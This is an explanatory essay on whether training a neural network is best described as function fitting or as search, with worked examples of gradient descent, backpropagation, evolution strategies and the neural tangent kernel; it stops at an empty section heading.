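# Is training a neural network function fitting or search?

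## What is a search, and what is function fitting?

An artificial neural network is a large formula whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer sets the weights by starting from random values and changing them a little at a time, so that the formula's outputs come closer to the outputs in a set of examples. Engineers call this training, and they use it to make chatbots, image classifiers and programs that predict the shapes of proteins.

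Writers commonly describe training in one of two ways. Some call it curve fitting, the same kind of work as drawing a line through points on a graph, but with a far more flexible line. Others call it a search through an enormous collection of possible programs for one that does the job. The choice of term affects what people expect of the trained network. People tend to trust a fitted curve near its points and distrust it elsewhere, whereas a program found by search might work everywhere, or might do the job in a way nobody intended. Both terms had settled meanings long before anyone applied them to large networks.

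### State-space search

Helmert (2026), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture course at the University of Basel, gives the standard definition of state-space search. A state space has a finite set of states, including a start state and some goal states, and a finite set of actions. Each action has a cost, and a rule determines which state it leads to. State-space search is the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from the start to a goal, or of proving that none exists. In the 15-puzzle, where numbered tiles slide around a four-by-four frame, every arrangement of the tiles is a state, every slide is an action, and the goal is the arrangement in numerical order.

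Helmert also uses a puzzle small enough to solve on paper. It starts with the number 1, and the goal is to reach 6 or 7. Each move either adds 1 or squares the number, then keeps only the last digit. From 1, adding gives 2 and squaring gives 1 again. From 2, the moves lead to 3 and 4. From 3 they lead to 4 and 9, and from 4 they lead to 5 and 6, since 4 squared is 16. Since 6 is a goal, the search ends with the path 1, 2, 4, 6. The search tried all shorter paths first, so no solution takes fewer than three moves.

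This procedure is blind, meaning it doesn't use any information about which states are promising. A heuristic is an estimate of how far a state is from the goal, and a search can use it to decide where to look next. If the estimate is the numerical gap to the nearest goal, 4 looks better than 3, and the search goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 6 without exploring what follows from 3. The estimate can also be wrong. The number 9 is only two away from 7, but its moves lead to 0 and 1, and the shortest route from 9 to a goal takes four moves.

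Heuristics matter because blind search soon becomes impractical. If every state has B successors, a search tree of depth D has B<sup>D</sup> branches. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, built a theory of intelligence around this problem in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). They argued that stating a problem means supplying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and that solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. Because any machine or person has limited time, intelligence in their view consists in generating good candidates early. The chess programs of the day generated trees of a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom looked at more than a hundred.

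Newell and Simon offered this as a generalisation from twenty years of experience, not as a theorem, and they admitted that few programs yet worked at an expert level. They noted that recognition can replace search: a chess master knows about 50,000 patterns, and recognising one brings a move to mind at once. A network that maps a position straight to a move would be doing something similar. They also used "search" broadly. They counted solving a simple algebraic equation as a search, although each step leads to exactly one next step. They said the same of linear programming, a method for finding the best value of a quantity under linear constraints, in which "the search does not branch" and every step makes progress. By that standard, most step-by-step calculation is search. The claim that training is a search could turn out to be false only in the narrower sense, which requires discrete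 states, allowed moves and an explicit goal test.

### Function fitting

Function fitting starts with a formula whose parameters have not been set. Fitting means choosing parameter values that make the formula's outputs match given examples. A loss function measures the mismatch as a single number.

Suppose we fit the line y = ax + b to three points, (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5). The usual loss for a line is the sum of the squared errors. With a = 1 and b = 1, the line gives 2, 3 and 4, and the loss is 1. With a = 1.5 and b = 1/3, the loss falls to 1/6, the lowest any line can reach. No line passes through all three points, so the best answer is the one with the lowest loss, and nothing here resembles a goal test. Algebra gives the best a and b directly, so no one has to search for them. Ajeya Cotra concedes this in *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, although the essay presents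 machine learning in general as a kind of search.

A neural network is a formula of the same type with many more blanks. Cotra describes a very small one with three inputs, two outputs and ten weights. Six of the weights form two weighted sums of the inputs. Each sum passes through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero and leaves other values unchanged. The remaining four weights combine the two results into two new sums, which pass through the same function and become the outputs. Large networks repeat this over dozens or hundreds of layers. Without the nonlinear step, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

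Each setting of the weights is a point in parameter space. Function space is the set of all input-output behaviours, and different points in parameter space can give the same function. In the ten-weight network, for example, swapping the two middle values along with their weights gives a different point in parameter space and the same function.

The usual training method is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In *Artificial Neural Networks* (1997), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell writes that algorithms such as gradient descent "tune network parameters to best fit a training set of input-output pairs".

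The final goal is generalisation, meaning good performance on inputs that were not in the training data, and a low loss on those pairs does not guarantee it. David Poole and Alan Mackworth illustrate this with two imaginary learners in their textbook chapter *Learning Issues* (2023). Both see the same examples, each labelled positive or negative. Learner P labels everything positive except the negative examples it saw, and learner N labels everything negative except the positive examples it saw. Both are right about every training example, but they disagree about every other input.

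For this reason practitioners hold back some examples as a test set and measure the finished network on those. *Learning From Data* (Abu-Mostafa et al., 2012) justifies this practice with Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose the N test examples are independent random draws from the inputs that the network will meet, and nobody used them to choose the network. Then the chance that the error rate on the test differs from the true error rate by more than ε is at most 2e<sup>−2ε²N</sup>. For a thousand examples and a margin of five percentage points, this bound is about 1.3 per cent. Because the guarantee depends on the random draw, it does not cover inputs from some other source. It also does not explain why a network should do well on the test in the first place.

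### Learning as a search through hypotheses

In 1982 Mitchell proposed that learning from examples is a search. The textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* (1997) illustrates this with a deliberately trivial task: predicting the days on which a friend will enjoy a water sport. Six attributes, such as the sky, the wind and the humidity, describe a day, and they allow 96 different days. For each attribute, a hypothesis either requires one particular value, allows any value, or allows none. Such hypotheses can be written in 5,120 ways, but only 973 of them differ in meaning, because all those that allow no value for some attribute reject every day and are therefore equivalent.

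Mitchell's FIND-S algorithm starts with the hypothesis that rejects every day and loosens it only as far as the examples require. The first good day is sunny and warm with normal humidity, strong wind, warm water and a steady forecast, so the hypothesis becomes that list. The next good day differs only in humidity, so FIND-S drops the humidity condition. A rainy, cold day on which the friend stayed unhappy doesn't change the hypothesis. The last good day has cool water and a changing forecast, so FIND-S drops the water and forecast conditions, leaving "sunny, warm, strong wind".

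This is a search in nearly the strict sense, because the hypotheses are states, loosening a condition is a move, and agreement with the examples is the test. It also makes a formula match data, as function fitting does. Lecture notes by Riddle (1999) apply the same picture to neural networks. Each assignment of weights is a hypothesis, and the space of hypotheses is continuous, so the search can follow the slope of the error. Poole and Mackworth describe nearly all the search techniques of machine learning as local search, which makes small changes to a candidate.

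So Mitchell could write about search in one chapter and about fitting in another without contradicting himself. But this idea of search is so broad that choosing a line for three points also counts as a search through the space of lines, even when algebra gives the answer in one step. Because the idea covers every learning method, we can't learn anything particular about neural networks from it alone.

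### Five rows out of eight

Abu-Mostafa and colleagues illustrate a difficulty that neither description removes, using an example small enough to check in full. The example uses functions that take three bits and return one bit. There are eight possible inputs, each with output 0 or 1, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 such functions. A learner sees the outputs for five inputs and has to predict the other three.

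| Input | Output seen | Odd number of 1s | Exactly one 1 | Learner P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | ? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | ? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | ? | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The five rows rule out all but eight of the 256 functions, and the table shows three of the survivors. A search that generates functions and checks them against the data stops at the first survivor it generates. If fitting uses the number of wrong rows as the loss, all eight survivors have a loss of zero. More computing time helps neither method. Whatever a learner guesses for the remaining three outputs, one survivor agrees with all three, three agree with two of them, three with one, and one with none.

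Taking a vote among the surviving candidates also fails, because the vote is tied on every unseen row. Mitchell shows in general form that for any candidate and any unseen row, another candidate differs from it only on that row and so fits the data just as well.

A learner needs an inductive bias to predict anything. This bias is whatever makes it prefer one function over others that fit the data equally well. Mitchell defines the term more exactly as a minimal set of assumptions from which, together with the data, the learner's predictions would follow logically. Suppose the learner assumes that the output depends only on how many 1s the input contains. In the data, 011 gave 0, so 101 and 110 must also give 0 because they too contain two 1s. The assumption doesn't determine the output for 111, because no example contained three 1s.

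The usual way to break such a tie is Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis. It is of limited help here because "an odd number of 1s" and "exactly one 1" are both short descriptions, and they disagree about 111. Learner N, which calls everything unseen negative, computes the second, so on these rows memorising gives the same function as a short rule. In an earlier edition of *Learning Issues*, Poole and Mackworth acknowledge the general problem that the simplest hypothesis depends on the language used to express it. Their main defence of the razor is that it works, presumably because the world has structure to find.

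Much of the bias in a search comes from the order in which it tries candidates, while the bias in function fitting comes from the formula and the method that sets the parameters. Riddle attributes the bias of neural networks to the interplay between gradient descent and the way weight settings map onto functions, and describes the result as roughly smooth interpolation: if two training points are positive and no negative lies between them, the network will tend to label the points between them positive. This was a rule of thumb in 1999, and how well it describes modern networks is an empirical question.

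### Three questions in one dispute

People who argue about whether training is fitting or search are often answering different questions. One is whether the training process is a search. Another is whether training produces what a search would have found, such as the shortest program that fits the data. A third is whether the trained network itself searches when it computes an answer.

A fitting process, the function it produces, and a larger system that uses the function can differ in whether they search. Algebra can fit a line to three points without any search in the ordinary sense, though trying every possible line would give the same result. Either way, computing a point on the finished line takes only multiplication and addition. In the Go program AlphaGo, trained networks estimate which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and a separate tree search uses those estimates as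 heuristics. The whole system searches, but this doesn't settle whether anything inside the networks does.

The programmer Zack Davis, in *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* (2024), calls deep learning a curve-fitting technique and cites recent textbooks for that usage. Cotra calls machine learning a search over computer programs, which is mostly a claim about the training process. The researcher Zach Furman argues that deep learning is a tractable form of program synthesis, the task of finding a program that reproduces given examples, but grants that gradient descent is nothing like listing programs and testing them one by one. Furman's claim is about the outcome of training, so Davis could reject it while accepting Furman's account of every training step.

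## What does gradient descent do at each step, and is that a search?

Davis and Furman can agree about every training step because a step is only a short piece of arithmetic. Gradient descent needs a loss, a starting value for each weight, and a small number called the step size, written η. It computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Then it changes every weight by the same rule and repeats:

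new w = w − η × (derivative of the loss with respect to w)

Suppose we fit y = wx to the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1. The loss is the average squared error, ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²], which simplifies to 2.5(w − 2)². Its derivative is 5(w − 2).

| Steps taken | w | Loss | Derivative | Next change in w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | −5 | +0.5 |
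| 2 | 1.5 | 0.625 | −2.5 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.156 | −1.25 | +0.125 |

Every step halves the distance to the best value, w = 2. The steps shrink because the slope gets gentler, while η stays the same. Whether w reaches 2 depends on η. With η = 0.2, the first step lands exactly on 2. With η = 0.4, w jumps between 0 and 4 forever, and with η = 0.5, it goes from 0 to 5 to −2.5 and keeps getting further from 2.

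Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the rule to a small sample of the examples at each step. From w = 0, the point (1, 2) alone would move w to 0.4, and (2, 4) alone would move it to 1.6. These average to 1, the value the full step gives, so SGD moves w in the right direction on average, and each step takes less computation.

### How backpropagation finds the derivatives

Each step of gradient descent on a network with a billion weights requires a billion derivatives. Backpropagation computes them all with one run forwards and one pass backwards. Increasing each weight slightly in turn and rerunning the network to see how the loss changes would take a billion runs.

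A network with two weights, u and v, multiplies its input x by u to get h, then multiplies h by v to get the output. If x = 1, u = 2, v = 3 and the correct output is 5, the network computes h = 2 and an output of 6, so the squared error is 1. At this point the error rises at a rate of 2 × (6 − 5) = 2 per unit of output. A small increase in v raises the output by h = 2 times as much, so the derivative of the error with respect to v is 2 × 2 = 4. A small increase in h raises the output by v = 3 times as much, so the derivative for h is 2 × 3 = 6. Since h = u × 1, the derivative for u is also 6. Both calculations use the rate of 2 found at the output. Each layer of a deep network likewise reuses results from the layer after it, so each weight adds little computation.

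The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that computing the full set of derivatives takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two or three times as much. In its timings for a thermodynamics formula with 50 variables, backpropagation took about twice as long as evaluating the formula, while changing the variables one at a time took nearly 29 times as long. The gap widens as the number of weights grows, because the bound for backpropagation doesn't depend on that number. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls this the cheap gradient principle and credits the observation to Phil Wolfe. Backpropagation does need more memory, because the backward pass uses the intermediate values from the forward run.

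### Methods that try candidates

Other training methods propose settings of the weights and score them. The crudest is guess and check, which draws weights at random until a network fits the data. In the one-weight example, suppose we draw w evenly from −10 to 10 and accept any value at least as good as the one gradient descent reached in three steps, which means any w between 1.75 and 2.25. One draw in 40 succeeds. If ten weights each had to land in a range that narrow, only one draw in 40<sup>10</sup>, or about ten thousand trillion, would succeed. The odds are better for real networks because many settings of the weights give the same function, and experiments with small networks have measured how much better.

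Hill climbing starts from one setting and makes a small random change. It keeps the change if the loss falls, and otherwise undoes it and tries another.

In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) used evolution strategies to train networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. At each step, the computer makes many copies of the network and adds a small amount of random noise to the weights of each copy. It scores every copy, multiplies each copy's noise by its score, and moves the original weights in the direction of the average of these products. A low score moves the weights away from that copy's noise.

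In the one-weight example at w = 0, adding noise of +0.1 to one copy and −0.1 to another gives losses of 9.025 and 11.025. Dividing the difference of −2 by the distance of 0.2 between the copies gives −10, exactly the derivative in the table. Salimans and colleagues also used mirrored pairs like this one. The method works even when the score has no usable derivative, as with points in a game, and is easy to spread over many machines. If every machine can regenerate the others' noise from a shared random seed, they only need to exchange scores.

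The fourth method uses a constraint solver, a program that takes logical conditions and either finds values that satisfy them or proves that none exist. The computer scientist James Bornholt tried this in *Can you train a neural network using an SMT solver?* (2018). An SMT solver is a constraint solver that can also handle arithmetic. Bornholt began with XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The solver found whole-number weights that give the right output for all four input pairs in a network with two hidden values, and proved that none exist for a network with no hidden values.

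Next, Bornholt took 20 photos of cats and 20 of aeroplanes, shrunk to 8 × 8 grey pixels. After 35 minutes the solver produced a network that classified 95 per cent of them correctly. Unlike gradient descent, the solver also proved that no other weights, and no other layout within the limits Bornholt had set, would do better on those photos.

The method worked poorly on anything larger. Bornholt gave the solver 100 handwritten digits and a network whose weights were single bits. After seven days it found weights that classified all 100 correctly, but the network got only 15 per cent of new digits right, when random guessing gets about 10. Bornholt didn't train the same network by gradient descent on the same images, so part of the failure may come from having so few examples. A simplified network that only had to separate one digit from the rest did better, with over 75 per cent accuracy for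 some digits. SGD can take a few examples at a time, but Bornholt concluded that the solver scales poorly because it needs all the training data at once, as conditions in a single problem that soon becomes intractable.

### What random directions cost

Hill climbing and evolution strategies both rely on random changes, which become less useful as the number of weights grows. We can picture the gradient, the full list of derivatives, as an arrow in a space with d dimensions, one per weight, and a random change as a second arrow of length 1 in a random direction. The cosine of the angle between them measures their alignment, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

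If we rotate the axes so that the gradient lies along the first one, the alignment is the random arrow's first coordinate. The squares of the arrow's d coordinates add up to 1, and every direction is equally likely, so each square is 1/d on average. The typical size of the alignment is therefore about 1/√d, and half the time the arrow points uphill. For 100 weights that size is 0.1, for a million it is 0.001, and for a billion it is about 0.00003. Over a short step, the fall in the loss is proportional to the alignment, so with a million weights, a random step that happens to go downhill lowers the loss by about a thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same length.

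Averaging over many tries improves the alignment slowly. When n is much smaller than d, the average of n tries has an alignment of at best about √(n/d). A network with ten times as many weights needs ten times as many tries for the same alignment, and each try takes longer because the network is larger.

Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured the correlation between the evolution strategies' direction and the true gradient on a network with 3.27 million weights that learned to read handwritten digits. With 10,000 tries per step, the correlation was 3.9 per cent, somewhat below the 5.5 per cent that the square-root rule predicts. Reaching 20 per cent took about 274,000 tries, which is 27 times as many for five times the correlation and close to what the rule predicts for such an increase.

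Even so, a correlation of 3.9 per cent was enough for the network to learn. After 2,000 steps it reached 97.0 per cent accuracy, against 98.7 per cent with SGD. SGD's direction is also noisy, as two gradients from different samples of 50 images had a correlation of only 39 per cent. The large difference was in computation, since the evolution strategies run needed 20 million evaluations of the network on samples of this size, while 2,000 steps of backpropagation took the equivalent of several thousand.

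But poor alignment with the gradient doesn't always slow learning. Salimans and colleagues point out that giving a linear model every input twice doubles its number of weights without making the problem harder. Random directions then align less well with the gradient, but the gradient is longer by the same factor, so a random step of a given length lowers the loss as much as before. The intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the weights have to move to solve the task, matters more than the number of weights. In *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026), gradient-free methods adjusted language models in fewer steps when the intrinsic dimension was lower, even in some cases where the model had more weights.

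*Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical result that helps explain why evolution strategies can adjust large language models whose weights gradient descent has already set. A random-direction update is almost at right angles to the gradient, but with enough tries it can still change the network's outputs in nearly the same way as a gradient update would. The error depends mainly on the number of tries and the number of outputs, and hardly on the number of weights.

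### Which parts of a search does training have?

Gradient descent has a space, the parameter space, and a score, the loss. It lacks most of the other parts of a state-space search.

| Method | Candidates scored at each step | Returns to earlier settings | Recognises a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | One, unrelated to the last | No | Yes, when the network fits |
| Hill climbing | One or more nearby | Yes, if the change fails | Usually not |
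| Evolution strategies | Often thousands nearby | No | Usually not |
| Constraint solving | Partial settings, many ruled out at once | Yes | Yes, and can prove there is none |
| Gradient descent | Only the current one | No | Usually not |

At each step of gradient descent, the current weights, the sample of examples and the step size completely determine the next weights, so there are no alternatives to list or choose between and no branch to return to. This would still count as search by Newell and Simon's broad standard, since they accepted searches that don't branch.

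Optimisation problems generally lack a goal test. In section *4.8 Optimization* of their textbook, Poole and Mackworth explain that a program can check whether a solution meets a set of strict conditions by looking at that solution alone, but can tell whether it is the best only by comparing it with others. In the example with two points, a loss of zero proves that w = 2 is best. For the three points in the previous section, the best line had a loss of 1/6, but that value alone doesn't prove that no line does better. Engineers training large networks usually stop when the computing budget runs out or when the results on held-back examples stop improving.

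Textbooks nevertheless classify gradient descent as a search. They call it local search, which makes small changes without recording the path or the states it has visited. According to *Local Search and Optimization Problems (Russell Norvig)*, a set of study notes on the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, local search is not systematic and might never explore the region where a solution lies. However, it uses little memory and can handle infinite spaces. Poole and Mackworth present gradient descent as local search for continuous quantities, and the University of California, Irvine, slides *chap 4 Local Search* list it under hill climbing.

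Cotra describes training as starting with random weights, measuring how well they do on some examples, finding a slight change that improves the result, and repeating. The simplest version would test a handful of random changes and keep the best, but this takes too much computation with billions of weights. SGD instead calculates the most helpful change, which Cotra compares to trying every possible direction at once. A footnote adds that these tries are "implicit rather than explicit". Cotra prefers words like "search" and "select" to "learn" and "teach", arguing that machine learning resembles natural selection more than human learning, but grants that this is largely an empirical question.

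The comparison holds for very small changes. Once we have the gradient, we can compute the slope in any direction with one multiplication per weight, without running the network again. But the slope is a poor guide to larger changes. At w = 0 in the worked example, the loss is 10 and its derivative is −10. Extrapolating from that slope gives a loss of 0 at w = 1, but the actual loss there is 2.5. A method that tried w = 1 would have found this out. Gradient descent also gets no information about distant settings, however good they are.

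### Why local steps rarely get trapped

A local method can stop at a local minimum, a point where every small change increases the loss although a better point exists elsewhere. Poole and Mackworth's section gives an example with one variable, x. To compute its loss, f, we subtract each of the numbers 1.3, 1.5, 2 and 4.5 from x separately, multiply the four differences together, double the product and add 15.

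Starting at x = 4.5 with a step size of 0.05, gradient descent jumps to 2.1 and then moves to the lowest point, near 3.8, where f is about 0.5. With a step size of 0.065, it first jumps to 1.38, inside a shallow dip where f is about 14.96, and stays in that dip. The usual remedy is to run gradient descent again from another random point and keep the best result, which is an ordinary search over starting points.

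A flat spot in the loss traps gradient descent only if the loss rises in every direction from it. With one weight, the loss has to rise on only two sides, but with a million weights, a single downhill direction among many is a way out. If each of d independent directions were equally likely to curve up or down, a flat spot would be a trap with probability 1/2<sup>d</sup>. This is an intuition, not a proof, because the directions in a real network don't curve independently with equal odds. Large networks also have more weights than they need, so many different settings work well enough.

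Salimans and colleagues likewise suggest that larger networks are easier to train because they have fewer local minima, where small networks can get stuck. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) describes a small network that was built to be able to represent a rapidly oscillating function but was practically unable to learn it, and local minima were common. So size helps, but gradient descent may still not find a good setting even when one exists.

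### Where the disagreement is about words

Davis and Cotra describe the same update rule, one as curve fitting and the other as local search, and no experiment on the rule could show that either is wrong. A result from Zhang and colleagues makes the choice look even more arbitrary. They added enough random noise to the gradient in SGD to match the 3.9 per cent correlation of evolution strategies, and the two methods' accuracy curves were almost identical, down to small fluctuations. Calling evolution strategies a search and SGD fitting would therefore mean describing nearly identical training runs in different ways. The match holds only when evolution strategies use small noise. With large noise, they improve the average score of a whole neighbourhood of weights and can end up at a different solution.

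In the forum discussion *Does it need to be either “pure search” or “no search”?*, one participant hesitates to call a few steps of gradient descent "search-like", which is a point about usage. The same participant also argues that gradient descent tends to produce networks that map inputs directly to actions, as a thermostat does, rather than networks that explore options. Researchers can check the second claim by looking inside trained networks.

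We can also test whether it matters how a network's settings are found. If training amounts to picking any setting that fits the data, networks found by guess and check should generalise as well as networks trained by gradient descent. If the reliance on local slopes matters, gradient descent should fail on some problems that have simple solutions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) that, for a class of simple problems, the gradient carries almost no information about the function to be learned, whatever the design of the network.

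## Does training adjust fixed features or build new ones?

"Curve fitting" suggests a formula, such as a line or a polynomial, whose terms are fixed in advance, so training only sets their coefficients. This describes some neural networks exactly. We can identify them by tracking how a gradient step changes the network's outputs as well as its weights.

### How one step changes the output

Write f(x) for the network's output at input x, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors on the training examples. Gradient descent moves each weight by η times a sum over the examples. Each example contributes its error, y<sub>i</sub> − f(x<sub>i</sub>), multiplied by the derivative of f(x<sub>i</sub>) with respect to that weight. A small change in a weight then changes the output at any input x by that change times the derivative of f(x) with respect to the same weight. Adding this up over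 all the weights gives

change in f(x) ≈ η × Σ<sub>i</sub> (y<sub>i</sub> − f(x<sub>i</sub>)) × K(x, x<sub>i</sub>)

To compute K(x, x<sub>i</sub>), we take the derivatives of the outputs at x and x<sub>i</sub> with respect to each weight, multiply them weight by weight, and add the products. K is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Here, two inputs are similar if the same changes in the weights move both outputs in the same direction. Each training example therefore changes the output at every input, including inputs outside the training data, in proportion to the example's remaining error and its similarity to that input.

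For the one-weight formula y = wx, the derivative of the output with respect to w is x, so K(x, x') = xx'. With w = 0 and the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), the errors are 2 and 4. A step of size 0.1 changes the output at x = 3 by 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3, which matches the change from moving w from 0 to 1. This kernel doesn't depend on w, so it stays the same throughout training. The two-weight network in the previous section has the output uvx, whose derivatives with respect to u and v are vx and ux. Its kernel is therefore (u² + v²)xx', which changes as training changes u and v.

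### When the kernel stays constant

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) named this kernel and proved that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of n units, and its output is a sum of n terms, each divided by √n. The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is then about 1/√n. If n weights each move by 1/√n in a helpful direction, the output changes by about n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1, which is enough to fit the data. With n = 10,000, each weight moves by only about 0.01 from a starting value of around 1, so the hidden units still compute nearly what they did at the start. The proof needs this division by √n. According to the survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), under the usual way of writing a network, the starting kernel grows without limit as the network widens.

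If the derivatives stay constant, the output after training is the starting output plus a weighted sum of the derivatives at x. The derivatives act as fixed features, and the changes in the weights are their coefficients. This is linear regression, the method used to fit a line, but with one feature per weight. For squared errors, algebra gives the final function directly, as it did for the line fitted to three points.

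The kernel also determines what the network learns first. Suppose two training inputs, A and B, each have a similarity of 1 to themselves and 0.8 to each other. The correct outputs are 3 and 1, and the network starts at 0 for both. The errors are then 3 = 2 + 1 and 1 = 2 − 1, with a shared part of 2 and a difference part of 1. Updates from the two examples reinforce each other on the shared part, which shrinks at a rate of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. They partly cancel on the difference, which shrinks at a rate of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. These rates are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. With a step size of 0.5, each step multiplies the shared error by 0.1 and the difference error by 0.9, so the network learns the shared part first.

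| Steps | Shared error | Difference error | Output for A (correct: 3) | Output for B (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 2.17 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 2.65 | 1.35 |
| 44 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 2.99 | 1.01 |

The network learns what A and B have in common in two steps, and takes 44 steps to learn how they differ. Meanwhile, the output for B overshoots its target and then returns to it. We can also calculate the final output for a new input C. If C has a similarity of 0.9 to both A and B and its output starts at 0, its output ends at 2.

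Jacot and colleagues computed the kernel's eigenvalues on 512 handwritten digits and found that the largest was 0.0457 and the second largest 0.00108. The largest corresponds to a pattern that is almost the same for every image, and a network in the kernel regime learns that pattern about 42 times as fast as the next one. Stopping training early leaves the slowest patterns unlearned, which can improve generalisation because those patterns are often noise.

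### Is every trained network a kernel machine?

The formula for a single step holds for any network, whether or not the kernel changes. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) adds up the steps over all of training. If the steps are very small, the final output at x is the starting output plus a sum, over the training examples x<sub>i</sub>, of a coefficient a<sub>i</sub> times a "path kernel". The path kernel is the total of K(x, x<sub>i</sub>) along the path the weights took.

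A kernel machine stores training examples and predicts by comparing each new input with them. Domingos concluded that deep networks do much the same, with the examples superimposed in the weights. He took this to cast doubt on the common view that deep networks discover new representations of the data. If he is right, it would also help explain why networks can fail abruptly on inputs far from their training examples.

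The algebra is sound, but it doesn't support such a strong conclusion. In an ordinary kernel machine with a predefined kernel, someone chooses the kernel before seeing the correct outputs, and the coefficients are the same for every new input. The path kernel depends on the training path, which depends on those outputs, so nobody can write it down until training is over. Domingos also acknowledges that his coefficients depend on the new input. An alternative version of the theorem sets them all to −1 by moving the training errors into the kernel, but the kernel's value then generally changes if we swap its two inputs, so it is no longer an ordinary measure of similarity. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) calls it an open question whether such models form a broader class than kernel machines.

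The theorem holds whether training leaves a network's features unchanged or rebuilds them completely, so we can't use it to determine which happened. If training changes the kernel, the network may well have learned a new representation, and the change in the kernel would reflect that.

### What decides whether the features change

In the network uvx, the starting weights affect how much the kernel changes during training. Suppose the correct output is 2x, so the product uv has to reach 2, and v starts at 0. If u starts at 100, v only has to reach 0.02, and u² + v² changes by less than one part in ten million. If u starts at 0.1, both weights grow to about 1.4, and u² + v² rises from 0.01 to 4. The kernel is proportional to u² + v², so it stays practically constant in the first run and grows 400-fold in the second, even though both runs end with the same function.

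*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that this is a general effect of scale. If we multiply a model's output by a large number, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, and training ends before the features have changed much. Almost any model with a starting output near zero can enter the kernel regime this way, whatever its width. Width matters because the output is usually scaled according to it. Dividing the sum over n hidden units by √n leads to the kernel regime, while dividing it by n lets the features keep changing however wide the network is. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) reports that even a network with small starting weights can enter the kernel regime if the weights in one layer are much larger than in another.

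Chizat and colleagues then tested whether image classifiers work well in the kernel regime. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, two standard networks trained normally classified 89.7 and 91.0 per cent of the test images correctly. Versions held in the kernel regime got 61.7 and 56.7 per cent, less than the 84.2 per cent of an older method with random fixed features. Part of the gap comes from slow training, because the kernel versions got only 61 and 55 per cent of their training images right. In other work, a specially designed kernel version reached 77.4 per cent. Still, the normal networks were clearly doing something that the kernel approximation does not capture.

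More data doesn't necessarily close the gap between networks whose features stay fixed (the kernel regime) and networks that learn features. In experiments reported in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019), the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of examples in the kernel regime, and to the square root with feature learning. At those rates, halving the error takes eight times as much data in the kernel regime and four times as much with feature learning.

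### Problems where fixed features need far more data

For some problems, fixed features provably need more examples than learned ones. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) surveys such results for targets that depend on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input space. A network can learn those directions, while a kernel's fixed features have to cover all the directions in the space.

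A counting argument shows why. Suppose each input is a list of 100 numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, and the correct output is x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>. The learner doesn't know which three numbers matter. There are 161,700 possible products of three, all uncorrelated, and a kernel that treats the numbers alike gives these products equal weight. After N examples, the kernel's prediction is a weighted sum of N functions, one per example. Averaged over the products, N functions can capture at most N/161,700 of each. With 10,000 examples that is at most about 6 per cent, so the kernel misses nearly all of the last term.

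Gradient descent with feature learning can find the terms one after another. It detects x<sub>1</sub> first, because x<sub>1</sub> is correlated with the output by itself. Once some hidden units depend on x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> becomes easier to detect, and then x<sub>3</sub>. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* defines the "leap" of a target, roughly the largest number of new inputs that the network has to pick up at once, and conjectures that training time grows as d<sup>max(leap, 2)</sup> for d inputs. The target above has a leap of 1, so training would take on the order of 100², or 10,000, steps. The product x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub> alone has a leap of 3 and would take on the order of a million. The proof covers only certain functions, two-layer networks and a modified form of SGD. If the conjecture is right, feature learning has a much larger advantage when a problem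 can be learned in intermediate steps.

### Learning in stages

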